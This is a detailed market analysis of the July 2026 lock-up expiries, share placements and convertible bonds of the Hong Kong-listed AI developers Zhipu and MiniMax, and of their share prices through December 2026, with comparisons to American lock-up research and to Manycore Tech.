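When a lock-up ends, the share price usually falls a little. In *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, Field and Hanka (2001) examined 1,948 American lock-ups, which typically lasted 180 days. Share prices fell by an average of 1.5% relative to the market over three days, and trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher.

Both effects were much larger at companies with venture capital backing, where the venture capitalists sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders. Field and Hanka could not fully explain why prices fell around a date that everyone knew in advance. A gain of 1.5% leaves little after trading costs, which may be why traders don't eliminate it.

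American lock-ups mainly cover shares that their holders owned before the IPO. Most of the MiniMax shares released in July were of this kind, many of them held by venture funds, but none of Zhipu's were. The American results therefore apply more directly to MiniMax and give a reason to expect a bigger fall in its share price.

### A record month for releases

Hong Kong's IPO boom of the previous year had left an unprecedented number of shares under lock-up. Zhang's *How to ride out Hong Kong’s US$274 billion lock-up expiry wave* reported in June that US$274 billion of them would become tradable over the next 12 months. Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026) put the July total at about HK$240 billion (US$30.6 billion), which is about a third more than the monthly average. Zhipu and MiniMax together made up more than a third of the July total, according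 to Chan's figures. The chip designer Iluvatar CoreX's lock-up expired on the same day as Zhipu's and covered 10.9 million cornerstone shares, or 4.28% of the company.

Stevan Tam of the broker Fulbright Financial told Chan that holders might want to lock in profits and that large placements could add to the selling. In a placement, a listed company quickly sells new shares to selected investors, usually below the market price. Technology companies launched placements worth up to HK$68 billion in total that week, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion*. Caixin reported that some investment banks were less worried and thought IPOs could raise more money in the second half of the year than in the first.

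Zhipu and MiniMax could not easily have sold new shares sooner, because Rule 10.08 of the exchange's listing rules generally bars a newly listed company from issuing shares, or agreeing to issue them, for six months after trading begins. That ban ended at almost the same time as the cornerstone lock-ups, so anyone buying either company's shares in early July had to allow for new supply from both existing holders and the company itself.

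### What the holders had said

On 7 July, four of Zhipu's eleven cornerstone investors said publicly that they meant to keep their shares. They were JSC, Luster LightTech and the investment firms WT Asset Management and Optimas Capital. Together they held about 18 million of the 25.68 million shares due for release, or nearly 70%.

罗 (2026) reported in *解禁日临近，智谱获近七成基石投资者表态长期持有* that JSC was "willing" to go on holding its shares. The other three would also continue to hold, and would sell in an orderly way if they later decided to sell. The statements did not specify a holding period or a minimum number of shares, so they did not extend the lock-up. JSC could have sold the next morning and risked only its reputation, although the damage might have been considerable because JSC invests Beijing state funds and Zhipu is a Beijing company.

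If all four did keep their shares, only about 7.7 million would have been added to the 17.4 million already trading. That would have increased the supply by 44%, far less than the two and a half times that the whole release implied.

Before its own expiry, MiniMax similarly announced that more than 80% of its pre-IPO and cornerstone shareholders were optimistic about the company in the long run and would keep holding. 中国基金报's *AI大模型龙头公司，解禁当日宽幅震荡，一度跌超20%* (2026) lists Alibaba, miHoYo, IDG, the investment firms Aspex, Boyu and Janchor, and some state investors among these shareholders. 刘 (2026) reported in *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元* that Alibaba and miHoYo had gone further and promised not to reduce their holdings.

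Press reports make clear that Zhipu's 70% is a proportion of the released shares, but MiniMax's 80% could be a proportion of the shares or of the shareholders. 财新's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026) reports that MiniMax released about 153 million shares. If the 80% refers to shares, the remaining fifth would be about 31 million by that count, nearly twice the company's whole free float before July. If it refers to shareholders, a few large holders outside the 80% could have had far more than that to sell. Heavy selling could therefore have happened even if the announcement was sincere.

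### Two expiry days

Zhipu's shares opened 2.9% lower on 8 July and at one point were down nearly 10%, according to 鲍. They then rose as high as HK$1,918 and closed at HK$1,825, up 13.35%. The cornerstone investors' shares, which had cost HK$2.98 billion in January, were worth HK$46.9 billion at the closing price.

Most of the market rose on the day Zhipu's lock-up expired, although press reports attributed much of Zhipu's gain to the holders' statements. 董 reported that the Hang Seng Tech Index gained almost 5% and Alibaba more than 12%. JPMorgan had also just raised its target price for Zhipu from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000. MiniMax, a more useful comparison, rose nearly 12% that day, although its own, much larger lock-up release was still a day away. Zhipu gained only one or two percentage points more than MiniMax.

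Zhipu's shares were also recovering from a fall two days earlier. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) gives an average closing price of HK$1,702.40 over the five trading days to 8 July. Together with the 14.6% fall that Chan reported for Monday 6 July, this implies closing prices of about HK$1,790 on Friday 3 July and HK$1,530 on Monday. The shares therefore closed on expiry day only about 2% higher than on Friday. Some holders may have sold early because they feared the expiry, and others may have bought back in when they saw little selling.

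| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | about HK$1,530 (−14.6%) | −3.3% | |
| 7 July | HK$1,610 (+5%) | about HK$324 | Zhipu's cornerstones make their statements |
| 8 July | HK$1,825 (+13.4%) | HK$362.60 (+12%) | Zhipu's lock-up expiry |
| 9 July | up 15% at midday | HK$297.40 (−18.0%) | MiniMax's lock-up expiry; Zhipu announces its placement |
| 10 July | down more than 10% in the morning | HK$268.60 (−9.7%) | MiniMax announces its fundraising |
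| 13 July | | HK$222.60 (−17.1%) | Zhipu completes its placement |

On the day MiniMax's lock-up expired, its shares opened less than 1% lower, then climbed to about HK$397, a gain of more than 9%. At 12:23, when the shares were still up nearly 4%, 财联社's *MINIMAX解禁首日港股AI双雄仍延续强势 智谱一度涨超20%* (2026) said that MiniMax, like Zhipu the day before, had broken the "curse" of lock-up expiries. In the afternoon the shares fell as low as HK$283.80, and they closed at HK$297.40, down 17.98%.

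More than half of MiniMax's one-day fall reversed the previous day's rise, so the one-day figure overstates the loss. The shares were down about 8% from their 7 July close. 金融界's *解禁首日雪崩！MINIMAX-W盘中大跌近20%* (2026) attributes the earlier rise to short-term traders betting that the holders' statements would prevent heavy selling.

### Who sold MiniMax

On 8 July investors traded 3.38 million MiniMax shares for HK$1.185 billion. On 9 July turnover rose to HK$6.84 billion, according to The Standard's *MiniMax plans to issue HK$6.5 billion of guaranteed convertible bonds*. Even at the day's highest price, that would be more than 17 million shares, as many as the company's entire free float the day before. At more typical prices, it was about 21 million.

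Turnover does not reveal how much the newly released holders sold, because day traders can buy and sell the same share several times. Net sales by broker are more informative. 证券时报's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！* (2026) lists the five brokers with the largest net sales on 9 July:

| Broker | Net sales (shares) |
|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2.52 million |
| CITIC CLSA | 0.53 million |
| CICC Hong Kong | 0.47 million |
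| Haitong International | 0.32 million |
| Goldman Sachs Asia | 0.25 million |

Before the expiry, several pre-IPO investors had moved shares into accounts at Morgan Stanley, and others into accounts at UBS, HSBC and elsewhere. Holders have to do this before they can sell on the exchange, though some may only have wanted the option to sell. Yuan Mei, a research director at the data company behind LiveReport, concluded that the sellers were mainly cornerstone and pre-IPO investors.

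The five brokers' net sales add up to 4.1 million shares. That is less than 3% of the release, which fits the claim that most holders were keeping their shares. But it is also about a quarter of the old free float, which may be enough to move the price sharply when buyers expect more sales to follow. We can't tell from these figures who was selling, because a broker's total combines all its clients, including short sellers, and released holders may have sold through brokers whose other clients were buying.

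### Zhipu's placement

Zhipu used the strong close on 8 July to sell new shares immediately. Its board did not need to ask shareholders for approval because they had granted it a general mandate at the annual meeting on 22 June, which allowed it to issue up to 20% more shares. The placement used less than a quarter of that mandate.

The placing agent, CICC, looked for buyers at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 a share. Zhipu and CICC signed their agreement at HK$1,588 before trading began on 9 July. Orders had exceeded the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Standard. The top price would have raised another HK$2.2 billion, but many buyers may have refused to pay more after the shares rose 13% in one day.

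CICC agreed to use its best efforts to find at least six independent buyers, but did not promise to take any leftover shares itself. It found buyers for all 19,780,000 shares, and Zhipu issued them on 13 July. The arithmetic is:

money raised = 19,780,000 × HK$1,588 = HK$31.41 billion

discount = (1,825 − 1,588) ÷ 1,825 = 12.99%

new shares as a share of the enlarged company = 19.78 million ÷ 465.62 million = 4.25%

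The discount looks large because the share price had just jumped. Zhipu sold at HK$1,588, only 1.4% below the close on 7 July, the last day of the lock-up, when investors still feared the expiry.

A placement dilutes existing shareholders in two ways. Their percentage of the company shrinks, so a holder with 1% of Zhipu ended up with 0.96%. They also lose a little value, because the new shareholders paid less than the market price:

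loss of value = new shares as a share of the enlarged company × discount

= 4.25% × 12.99% ≈ 0.55%

This loss is small, and existing holders recover it if the company earns enough on the money it raised. The high share price also limited the dilution, since Zhipu sold fewer than half as many shares as in its IPO.

The placement had a larger effect on the supply of tradable shares. Its 19.78 million new shares equalled 77% of the number cornerstones had become free to sell the day before. The lock-up expiry and the placement together raised the number of tradable shares from 17.4 million to 62.8 million, 3.6 times the earlier level. The cornerstones' statements had removed perhaps 18 million shares from the likely supply, and the company added slightly more than that within a day.

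Zhipu promised not to issue more shares, apart from awards to staff, until 60 days after the placement was completed. This restriction applied only to the company. The cornerstones remained free to sell, and the placement announcement mentions no lock-up for the buyers.

Zhipu had spent over 93% of its net IPO proceeds by the end of June. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) assigns 55% of the new money to research and development, including computing power, 15% to expansion and acquisitions, and 30% to working capital and the company's finances. The placing raised about nine times Zhipu's adjusted loss for 2025. Baker McKenzie, which advised the placing agent, called the placing the world's first follow-on share sale by a standalone developer of large language models.

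### MiniMax's shares and bonds

MiniMax announced its own fundraising on 10 July, after a much worse day in the market. It sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268, 9.9% below the previous close, and raised HK$9.54 billion. MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* puts the new shares at 10.19% of the enlarged company, more than twice the proportion Zhipu sold.

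The fall on expiry day meant the sale diluted existing shareholders more. At the same discount to the 8 July close, MiniMax could have charged about HK$327 a share and raised the same sum with 29.2 million shares. It sold another 6.4 million shares, or about 2% of the company, because it waited two days, though Rule 10.08 probably left it little choice but to wait.

MiniMax raised another HK$6.5 billion by selling convertible bonds due in 2027. A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price, in this case HK$335. Someone with HK$1 million of the bonds could take about 2,985 shares instead of repayment. At a share price of HK$400, those shares would be worth HK$1.19 million, so the bondholder would gain by converting. At HK$250, they would be worth HK$746,000, so the bondholder would choose repayment.

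The conversion price was 25% above the HK$268 that buyers of the new shares paid, and 12.6% above the close on 9 July. If every bondholder converted, MiniMax would issue a further 19.4 million shares:

HK$6.5 billion ÷ HK$335 = 19.4 million shares

MiniMax's filing describes the bonds as zero-coupon, so they pay no regular interest. The Standard, citing a Bloomberg report on the sales documents, gives an annual coupon of 2.75% and repayment at 102.75% of the sum lent. Both accounts can be correct if 2.75% is the bondholders' yield, paid in one sum at the end. MiniMax would then owe about HK$6.68 billion in 2027 if no bondholder converted.

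Convertible bonds delay dilution and may avoid it, but only if the company can repay the money. If its shares stay below HK$335, MiniMax will need several billion Hong Kong dollars in 2027 to repay the bonds, and might have to raise the money by selling more shares at a low price.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold | 19.78 million | 35.6 million |
| Price | HK$1,588 | HK$268 |
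| Discount to previous close | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Raised from shares | HK$31.41 billion | HK$9.54 billion |
| Raised from bonds | none | HK$6.50 billion |
| New shares as a share of the enlarged company | 4.25% | 10.19% |
| The same, if all bonds convert | 4.25% | 14.9% |
| Existing holders' loss of value from the discount | 0.55% | 1.0% |
| New shares compared with free float before July | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
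| New shares compared with the July release | 77% | about 23% |

The MiniMax figure in the last row uses 财新's count of 153 million released shares. On that count, and excluding any bond conversion, about 206 million MiniMax shares could trade after the placement, twelve times as many as before July.

MiniMax planned to spend 80% of the money on computing infrastructure and model research. According to 证券时报, it had already used 77% of the IPO money set aside for those purposes, because it was building infrastructure faster than planned. According to the company, more than 20 sovereign and long-term funds increased their stakes through the deal, as did several pre-IPO and cornerstone investors (Liu, 2026, *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day*). If so, some of the holders who had just become free to sell were buying more. But MiniMax had an interest in publicising this, and Liu does not give the amounts.

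The founder, Yan Junjie, also promised to give 4% of his stake to employees over four years and to take no pay until artificial general intelligence arrives. These promises may have reassured staff, but they did not reduce the number of new shares that buyers had to absorb.

### The market's response to the new shares

Zhipu's shares kept rising on the morning of 9 July, when it announced its placement. They were up by more than 20% at one point and by 15% at midday, when they traded at about HK$2,100. Investors who had agreed before trading began to pay HK$1,588 a share had a paper gain of nearly a third by midday.

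This suggests that new supply does not always push a price down, but in a placement, unlike a lock-up expiry, the company finds buyers before it issues the shares, so the new supply arrives with matching demand. Investors may also have welcomed the money because it removed any near-term doubt about how Zhipu would pay for its research.

The rise ended on 10 July, when Zhipu's shares were down more than 10% by 11:17 a.m., according to 第一财经's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). Buyers in the placement would not receive their shares until 13 July, but those who could borrow shares had a good reason to sell them short and secure their gains. Existing shareholders also had reason to take profits after two days of steep rises.

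MiniMax fell 9.68% on 10 July and closed at HK$268.60, HK$0.60 above the placement price. Existing holders lost only about 1% from the discount, which explains little of this fall. But other investors could see from the sale that large institutions were willing to pay only HK$268, so they had less reason to pay HK$297. On 13 July, the day before the placement's buyers received their shares, the stock fell another 17.13% to HK$222.60, which was 17% below the price they had agreed to pay.

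The convertible bonds may have added to the selling, because many buyers of such bonds are hedge funds that sell the company's shares short at the same time. They profit on the short position if the share price falls, and can still claim repayment of the bond, while the right to convert covers their loss if the price rises. This hedging may also account for part of the short position of 16.3 million MiniMax shares in October, so some of those short sellers may not have been betting that the company was overpriced.

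### Explaining the difference

The size of the release is the most obvious explanation. MiniMax freed about 48% of its shares by 财新's count, compared with 5.8% for Zhipu. The two releases were much closer in value, at about HK$55 billion for MiniMax and HK$41.3 billion for Zhipu, based on the last closing price before each expiry. If size is the reason, it must have mattered relative to each company's usual trading and pool of buyers. MiniMax's release equalled 47 days of trading at the pace of 8 July.

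Zhipu also had a larger pool of buyers because mainland investors could already buy its shares through Stock Connect. Yuan told 证券时报 that this gave Zhipu a steady inflow, whereas MiniMax's lock-up expired in a "liquidity vacuum". The argument is plausible, but trading in early July only partly supports it. Zhipu's shares fell almost 17% on 2 July and 14.6% on 6 July, even though mainland investors could buy them.

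The type of holder, like the size of the release, suggests that MiniMax faced more selling pressure than Zhipu. Only MiniMax's release included the pre-IPO shares of venture funds, the most aggressive sellers in the American data. If Zhipu's four cornerstones kept their word, its effective float grew by less than half. The illustration by Hong and colleagues gives a price fall of no more than about 5% for an increase of that size, which a general rise in the market could easily have hidden.

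A fund's age and its need to return cash probably matter more than the size of its profit. Investors often want to secure large profits, and on that basis Zhipu's cornerstones had more reason to sell than MiniMax's. By 8 July, Zhipu's cornerstones had made more than 15 times their money, while MiniMax's had roughly doubled theirs. Some of MiniMax's early investors had made over 25 times their money, but those from its last private round had made only about three times theirs.

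News about the two businesses generally favoured Zhipu but does not explain the timing. Analysts had criticised MiniMax's M3 model since June, and Citi cut its target price to HK$533 on 6 July, three days before the expiry. That target was still far above the market price, and Goldman Sachs and Bank of America also recommended the shares. On the afternoon of 9 July, the expiry was the most important known event for MiniMax. Traders may also have guessed that the company would follow Zhipu with a share sale, as it did the next morning.

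The general market helps to explain why both companies rose by similar percentages on 8 July. Neither the market nor the wave of releases across Hong Kong explains why MiniMax fell 18% on a day when Zhipu was up 15% at midday, since both companies faced the same conditions.

The expiry therefore probably contributed to MiniMax's fall on 9 July. Comparing these two companies cannot show how much it contributed, or which of their differences mattered most, because MiniMax had the larger release, more venture funds among its holders, no Stock Connect buyers and a less popular new model. From 10 July the new share sale also affected MiniMax's price, so the 39% fall over three trading days does not measure the expiry's effect.

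Ordinary volatility also makes the effect of an expiry hard to measure. Over the five trading days to 8 July, Zhipu's closing price moved by an average of about 10% a day, and its two largest moves were falls on days without an expiry. With swings that large, a researcher would need several hundred expiries to distinguish the average effect of −1.5% in the American data from chance. MiniMax's 18% fall stands out more, but its shares fell almost as far on 13 July, when no lock-up ended.

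Zhipu's rise is likewise weak evidence that its expiry was harmless. By 7 July the shares had already fallen 46% from their highest price on 22 June, and 孙 (2026), in *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿*, links the fall to the approaching expiry. If that is even partly right, some of the expiry's effect came before 8 July, and the shares rose that day because investors were relieved that the selling had not been worse.

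## Prices and shareholders from mid-July to December 2026

After falling when the lock-up expired, MiniMax's shares had recovered to HK$356 by 3 September, 2% below their close on the day before the expiry. They then began a longer fall, dropping below the offer price of HK$165 on 22 October and hitting a record low on 23 November, more than four months after the July expiry and well before the next one in January.

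| Date | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | 1,825 | 362.60 | Zhipu's lock-up expiry |
| 13 July | | 222.60 | |
| 6 August | | 304.60 (afternoon) | MiniMax joins Stock Connect |
| 21 August | | 343 (midday) | |
| 3 September | | 356 (morning) | |
| 22 October | 447 (low) | 160.70 | MiniMax falls below its offer price |
| 30 October | about 484 | about 161 | |
| 23 November | | 97.40 (morning) | MiniMax's record low |
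| 4 December | | about 156 | Day after MiniMax launches its M4 model |
| 7 December | | 175.20 (midday) | MiniMax joins another index |

Prices are closing prices unless noted. The 30 October prices are calculated from the SFC's figures for the number and value of shares sold short, and the 4 December price from the percentage rise on the next trading day.

Zhipu's shares rose by nearly 30% at one point on 21 July. But by 22 October they were 85% below their June peak, and MiniMax's were 88% below their March peak, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026).

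### Mainland buyers

MiniMax's shares were up 20% on the afternoon of 6 August, the first day mainland investors could buy them through Stock Connect. Turnover had reached HK$7.84 billion, or about 26 million shares, more than on the day the lock-up expired.

Anyone who knew the Stock Connect rules could have worked out this date months earlier, and the lock-up expiry was just as predictable. Yet the shares fell 18% when the lock-up expired and rose 20% when the expected buyers arrived, which supports the argument that MiniMax was short of buyers in July. But DeepSeek, a rival Chinese developer, announced steep price increases on the day of the 20% rise, which would also have helped MiniMax.

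The rally let holders who had not sold in July sell at slightly more than the expiry day's closing price. The rally also limits how much of the autumn fall Stock Connect can explain, because MiniMax lost more than half its value after mainland investors gained access.

证券时报 reported that mainland investors held 19.52% of all shares eligible for Stock Connect on 3 December. They held more than 20% of 272 companies and less than 1% of 22 others. Their stake in Zhipu as a whole could not have reached 19.52%, because only about 13.5% of its shares could trade.

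A 19.52% stake in MiniMax would be about 69 million shares, worth HK$12 billion at the 7 December price. In the spring, Bloomberg Intelligence had forecast mainland buying of up to HK$47 billion. Even if mainland investors bought as many shares as the forecast implied, their holding would now be worth about a quarter of that sum.

### Who sold

Nobody outside the companies and their brokers can trace most of the selling. Hong Kong law requires a shareholder to disclose a holding of 5% or more of a class of voting shares, and to report again when the holding crosses a whole percentage point. An ordinary investor who holds less than 5% can sell everything without publicly disclosing the sale.

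In July, 5% of MiniMax's Class A shares was about 12 million shares. ADIA, one of the largest cornerstones, had bought about 3.06 million. Only Alibaba was clearly above the 5% threshold, because of the shares it already owned. For Zhipu, 5% of the H shares was about 11 million, or 43% of what all eleven cornerstones bought together, so at most two of them could have crossed the threshold with their IPO shares alone.

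Filings required by law can therefore be used to check only some of the July statements. Alibaba and miHoYo had promised not to reduce their MiniMax holdings, and both held enough that a large sale would require a filing. Either could still have sold up to about 2.7 million shares without crossing a percentage point and having to file. Most of MiniMax's other early investors could have sold a far larger share of their holdings without disclosing it, so nobody could check their actions against the company's claim that over 80% of holders would stay.

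Company reports don't yet show large shareholders' holdings after the expiry. MiniMax published its interim report on 30 September, but it covers the six months to 30 June, before any of the locked-up holders could sell. The annual report for 2026 will be the first to show those holdings.

In its account of the October falls, 证券时报 names a seller at the toymaker Bloks but none at Zhipu or MiniMax. A company belonging to Bloks's controlling shareholder group sold 3.85 million shares that month, about 1.56% of Bloks, for HK$251 million. Bloks shares fell by more than 20% during the next morning's trading, which reduced the company's market value by far more than the sale raised.

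### What the cornerstones made

A MiniMax cornerstone investor that sold at the close on expiry day made 80%, while one that waited until 22 October had a small loss. The table treats each group as if it had kept all its IPO shares until the date shown.

| Company and date | Share price | Value of cornerstones' shares | Gain or loss since the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 9 July | HK$297.40 | HK$4.90 billion | +80% |
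| MiniMax, 22 October | HK$160.70 | HK$2.65 billion | −3% |
| MiniMax, 23 November | HK$97.40 | HK$1.61 billion | −41% |
| MiniMax, 7 December | HK$175.20 | HK$2.89 billion | +6% |
| Zhipu, 8 July | HK$1,825 | HK$46.9 billion | +1,471% |
| Zhipu, 22 October (low) | HK$447 | HK$11.5 billion | +285% |
| Zhipu, 30 October | about HK$484 | HK$12.4 billion | +317% |

Zhipu's gain had probably shrunk by late November. Its shares were down more than 10% on the morning of 16 November, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型概念股走低 MINIMAX跌超13%* (2026), and opened sharply lower again a week later.

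Four Zhipu cornerstones promised on 7 July to hold their 18 million shares. If they did, their holdings lost about HK$24 billion in value between the expiry day's close and the end of October. The shares were still worth more than four times what the cornerstones had paid, which may have made holding easier for them than for MiniMax's cornerstones.

The guaranteed allocation also looks less valuable for a MiniMax investor that kept its shares. ADIA needed a share price of about HK$168 to do as well as an ordinary bidder that sold its small allotment on the first day. The price was above that in July and on 7 December, but below it for much of the autumn.

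Investors in the July placements did much worse than the cornerstone investors. Zhipu's buyers paid HK$31.41 billion for shares that were worth about HK$9.6 billion on 30 October, a fall of 70%. MiniMax's buyers were down 35% on 7 December. Zhipu's existing shareholders benefited because the company had sold a 4% stake at more than three times the 30 October price.

### Growth did not slow

MiniMax's first-half revenue rose 283.1% from a year earlier to about US$117 million, more than in the whole of 2025. Second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue. There is no sign in these results that a collapse in sales drove the share price down.

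The business had also changed. 东方财富网's *MINIMAX-W(00100)早盘跌超7%* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| US$ million | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services for businesses and developers | 9.2 | 73.9 | +703% |
| Consumer products | 21.2 | 42.6 | +101% |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 20.8 | +465% |

Consumer products had brought in two-thirds of revenue in 2025, but businesses and developers now accounted for 63%. Gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the services) rose from about 12% of revenue to 18%. That still left little to pay for research, and MiniMax lost US$358 million in six months, about three times its revenue.

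MiniMax's annual recurring revenue rose from US$150 million in February to more than US$800 million in August. Orient Securities, a Chinese broker, attributed most of the increase to the M3 text models and a smaller part to H3, a video model released in late July. Customers were therefore more willing to pay for M3 than investors had feared in June.

Dividing MiniMax's market value by its August recurring revenue shows how much the valuation changed:

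3 September: US$16.1 billion ÷ US$0.8 billion ≈ 20

22 October: US$7.3 billion ÷ US$0.8 billion ≈ 9

23 November: US$4.4 billion ÷ US$0.8 billion ≈ 5.5

In mid-May, the same calculation with February's recurring revenue had given about 220. Those who were optimistic in the spring were therefore broadly right about sales but still lost most of their money, because investors later paid much less for each dollar of sales. Recurring revenue may exaggerate the change, since customers can leave.

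Zhipu's share price continued to decline despite good business news in the autumn. Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model in October under a revenue-sharing deal, and Zhipu's own platform passed 10 million developers in November, according to headlines in 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026).

### How much of the fall was a fading scarcity premium?

Between 8 July and 30 October, MiniMax's share price fell 56% and Zhipu's fell 73%. The lock-up expiry and share sale had multiplied MiniMax's tradable shares by about twelve, compared with 3.6 times at Zhipu. If the shortage of tradable shares had been the main support for both prices, MiniMax should have fallen further than Zhipu.

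Investors may already have allowed for the release of MiniMax's locked-up shares. MiniMax's stock had lost nearly three-quarters of its value between March and early July, whereas Zhipu's peaked only in late June and had more of its premium left to lose. Measured from their peaks, the two falls were almost the same. This explanation is reasonable, but if a premium can disappear months before or after an expiry, the effect of the expiry is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes of opinion.

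Zhipu may still have had a premium at the end of October. It was worth about 280 times its 2025 revenue, compared with about 92 times for MiniMax, although Zhipu had the lower multiple in January. Tradable shares made up 13.5% of Zhipu and roughly 59% of MiniMax. Miller's argument could explain the difference in valuation, but so could a belief among investors that Zhipu had the better models.

MiniMax's recovery in August is harder to explain with a scarcity premium. By 3 September, holders had been free to sell about half the company for eight weeks, yet the price was back at its pre-expiry level. New buyers and better sales could have offset the extra supply. If they did, the extra supply alone was not enough to keep the price down, and something else must have changed before October.

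财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the fall below the offer price. MiniMax had gone a long time without a highly capable new model, and technology shares were falling around the world. After M3, MiniMax took more than four months to release its next full text model, around 20 October, with only a preview of a smaller model in late September. It priced the October model far below its predecessor to attract cost-conscious customers. The shares fell below the offer price two days after 财新网 reported the lower pricing. Investors may have read the price cut as a sign that MiniMax could no longer charge for having one of the best models.

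But the model gap can't explain Zhipu's larger fall, so the causes common to both companies must have mattered. On 15 October both fell by more than 10%. On 23 November, when MiniMax hit its record low, 钛媒体's *港股人工智能股多数走弱，MINIMAX跌超7%* reported that other AI shares in Hong Kong were also down. In the previous American session, Oracle had lost 8.5% and Meta 5.9%. By then South Korea had activated a fund to support its stock market.

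The Hang Seng Tech Index closed at 3,469 on 4 December, according to 金融界, down about 37% from around 5,500 at the end of 2025. MiniMax closed that day 6% below its offer price, so an investor who bought in the IPO and held the shares lost less than the index did.

Someone who bought in July did much worse against the index. MiniMax fell 57% between 8 July and 4 December. The index would have had to start from about 8,100, nearly 50% above its level at the end of 2025, to have fallen as far. General weakness in technology shares probably explains a substantial part of the fall, but not all of it.

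More listed rivals could also have eased the shortage of AI developers to invest in. By December investors could buy shares in Anthropic, which had just closed at a record high, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念短线走高，MINIMAX涨逾15%，智谱涨逾5%* (2026). Anthropic's rise shows that investors had not turned against model developers in general. It is also consistent with investors moving some of their money from Zhipu and MiniMax to Anthropic, though nobody has traced such a movement.

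### A larger release with weaker growth

Manycore Tech (群核科技), a Hangzhou company that makes software for designing and simulating indoor spaces, had a larger lock-up expiry than MiniMax. It listed in April at HK$7.62 a share. On 19 October, the lock-up ended on 1.599 billion shares, or 92.64% of the company. At most 7.36% could have traded before that, so the number of tradable shares rose to at least 13.6 times its earlier level.

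Manycore's shares lost more than half their value between the start of October and 22 October. Management promised not to sell for 12 months, but did so the day after the lock-up expired, when other holders were already free to sell, and the price kept falling. Zhipu's cornerstone investors had made their statements before their lock-up expired, when they could still influence what traders expected.

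MiniMax had a release of similar proportions, and its shares fell 39% in three trading days, then recovered. Manycore's shares had made no similar recovery by late October. Growth is an obvious difference between the companies. Manycore's first-half revenue rose 1.5%, compared with 283% at MiniMax, so new buyers had little reason to take Manycore's extra shares.

Manycore's shares had traded below the offer price throughout October, so its cornerstones faced losses when they became free to sell, while MiniMax's cornerstones had large profits to secure. Manycore's shares still fell further. Some of its cornerstones may have wanted to sell before their losses grew.

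Manycore is also an imperfect comparison because the market was much weaker in October than in early July. Its lock-up expired in the same week that MiniMax fell below its offer price. Releasing more than 90% of a company's shares would probably have been difficult in any month, but part of Manycore's fall was due to the general decline that also hit Zhipu and MiniMax.

### The December rebound

MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December, and its shares rose from about HK$111 to HK$175 in less than three trading days. They gained 19% on the day of the launch (马, 2026, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*) and 17% the next day, after being up 48% at one point. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell on both days.

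M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and ranked first among open models on several tests of software engineering. 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) attributes much of the attention to M4's ability to run on Huawei and Alibaba chips. The United States had recently tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, so a model that could serve customers on Chinese hardware was worth more to investors than it might have been a year earlier. MiniMax did not train M4 on Huawei or Alibaba chips, so part of the risk from US restrictions remains.

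Zhipu rose as much as 20% on 4 December but closed only about 2% higher. Investors evidently saw M4 mainly as good news for MiniMax.

Good news still lifted MiniMax's price by nearly half in one morning, even though the company had about twelve times as many tradable shares as before July. A small float may magnify such moves, but it isn't necessary for them. MiniMax's turnover fell, as the model by Hong and colleagues predicts for a larger float. Investors traded about a fifth of its tradable shares on 8 July and about an eighth on 6 August, even though 6 August was an exceptionally busy day.

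Index funds may have contributed on 7 December, when MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index (伊, 2026, *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*). The index compiler had announced the change on 20 November. In May, the expectation of joining an index had helped raise the shares by a double-digit percentage, but in December they fell to their record low on the trading day after MiniMax joined.

### Shanghai listings and the January releases

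Both companies' plans to list in Shanghai became less attractive as their share prices fell. MiniMax had signed a listing guidance agreement at the end of May, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*, and Zhipu had begun preparing earlier. Under such an agreement, a securities firm prepares the company to meet mainland rules before it applies to list. The agreement does not commit the company to a date.

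Hopes for these listings had moved the shares in June. MiniMax closed up 23.9% at HK$615.50 on 22 June. 中金在线's *MiniMax单日大涨近24%，科创板扩围+开源M3双轮驱动* (2026) linked the rise to technology companies' wider access to Shanghai's STAR Market and to enthusiasm for M3. The shares had lost all of that gain by 2 July.

At the end of October, Zhipu's plan to raise RMB15 billion would have diluted existing shareholders by about 8%, up from about 2% in early June. The July placement raised almost twice that amount, so Zhipu needs the money less urgently, but it had spent its IPO proceeds within six months.

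MiniMax has a firmer deadline because its convertible bonds fall due in 2027. The conversion price of HK$335 is nearly double the 7 December share price, and at that share price bondholders would ask for cash instead of shares. The company's share count had risen by only about 3 million since the July placement, so bondholders had converted at most about a sixth of the bonds. If they convert no more, MiniMax will owe between HK$5.6 billion and HK$6.7 billion, or roughly a tenth of its market value in early December. A Shanghai listing could raise the money if it happens in time.

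The lock-ups ending in January will matter more for Zhipu than for MiniMax. About 178 million older Zhipu shares will start to become tradable, nearly three times the number that could trade after the July placement. They were worth HK$325 billion at the close on 8 July and about HK$86 billion at the end of October. The MiniMax directors' 91.5 million shares, worth HK$16 billion on 7 December, would increase that company's tradable shares by less than half.
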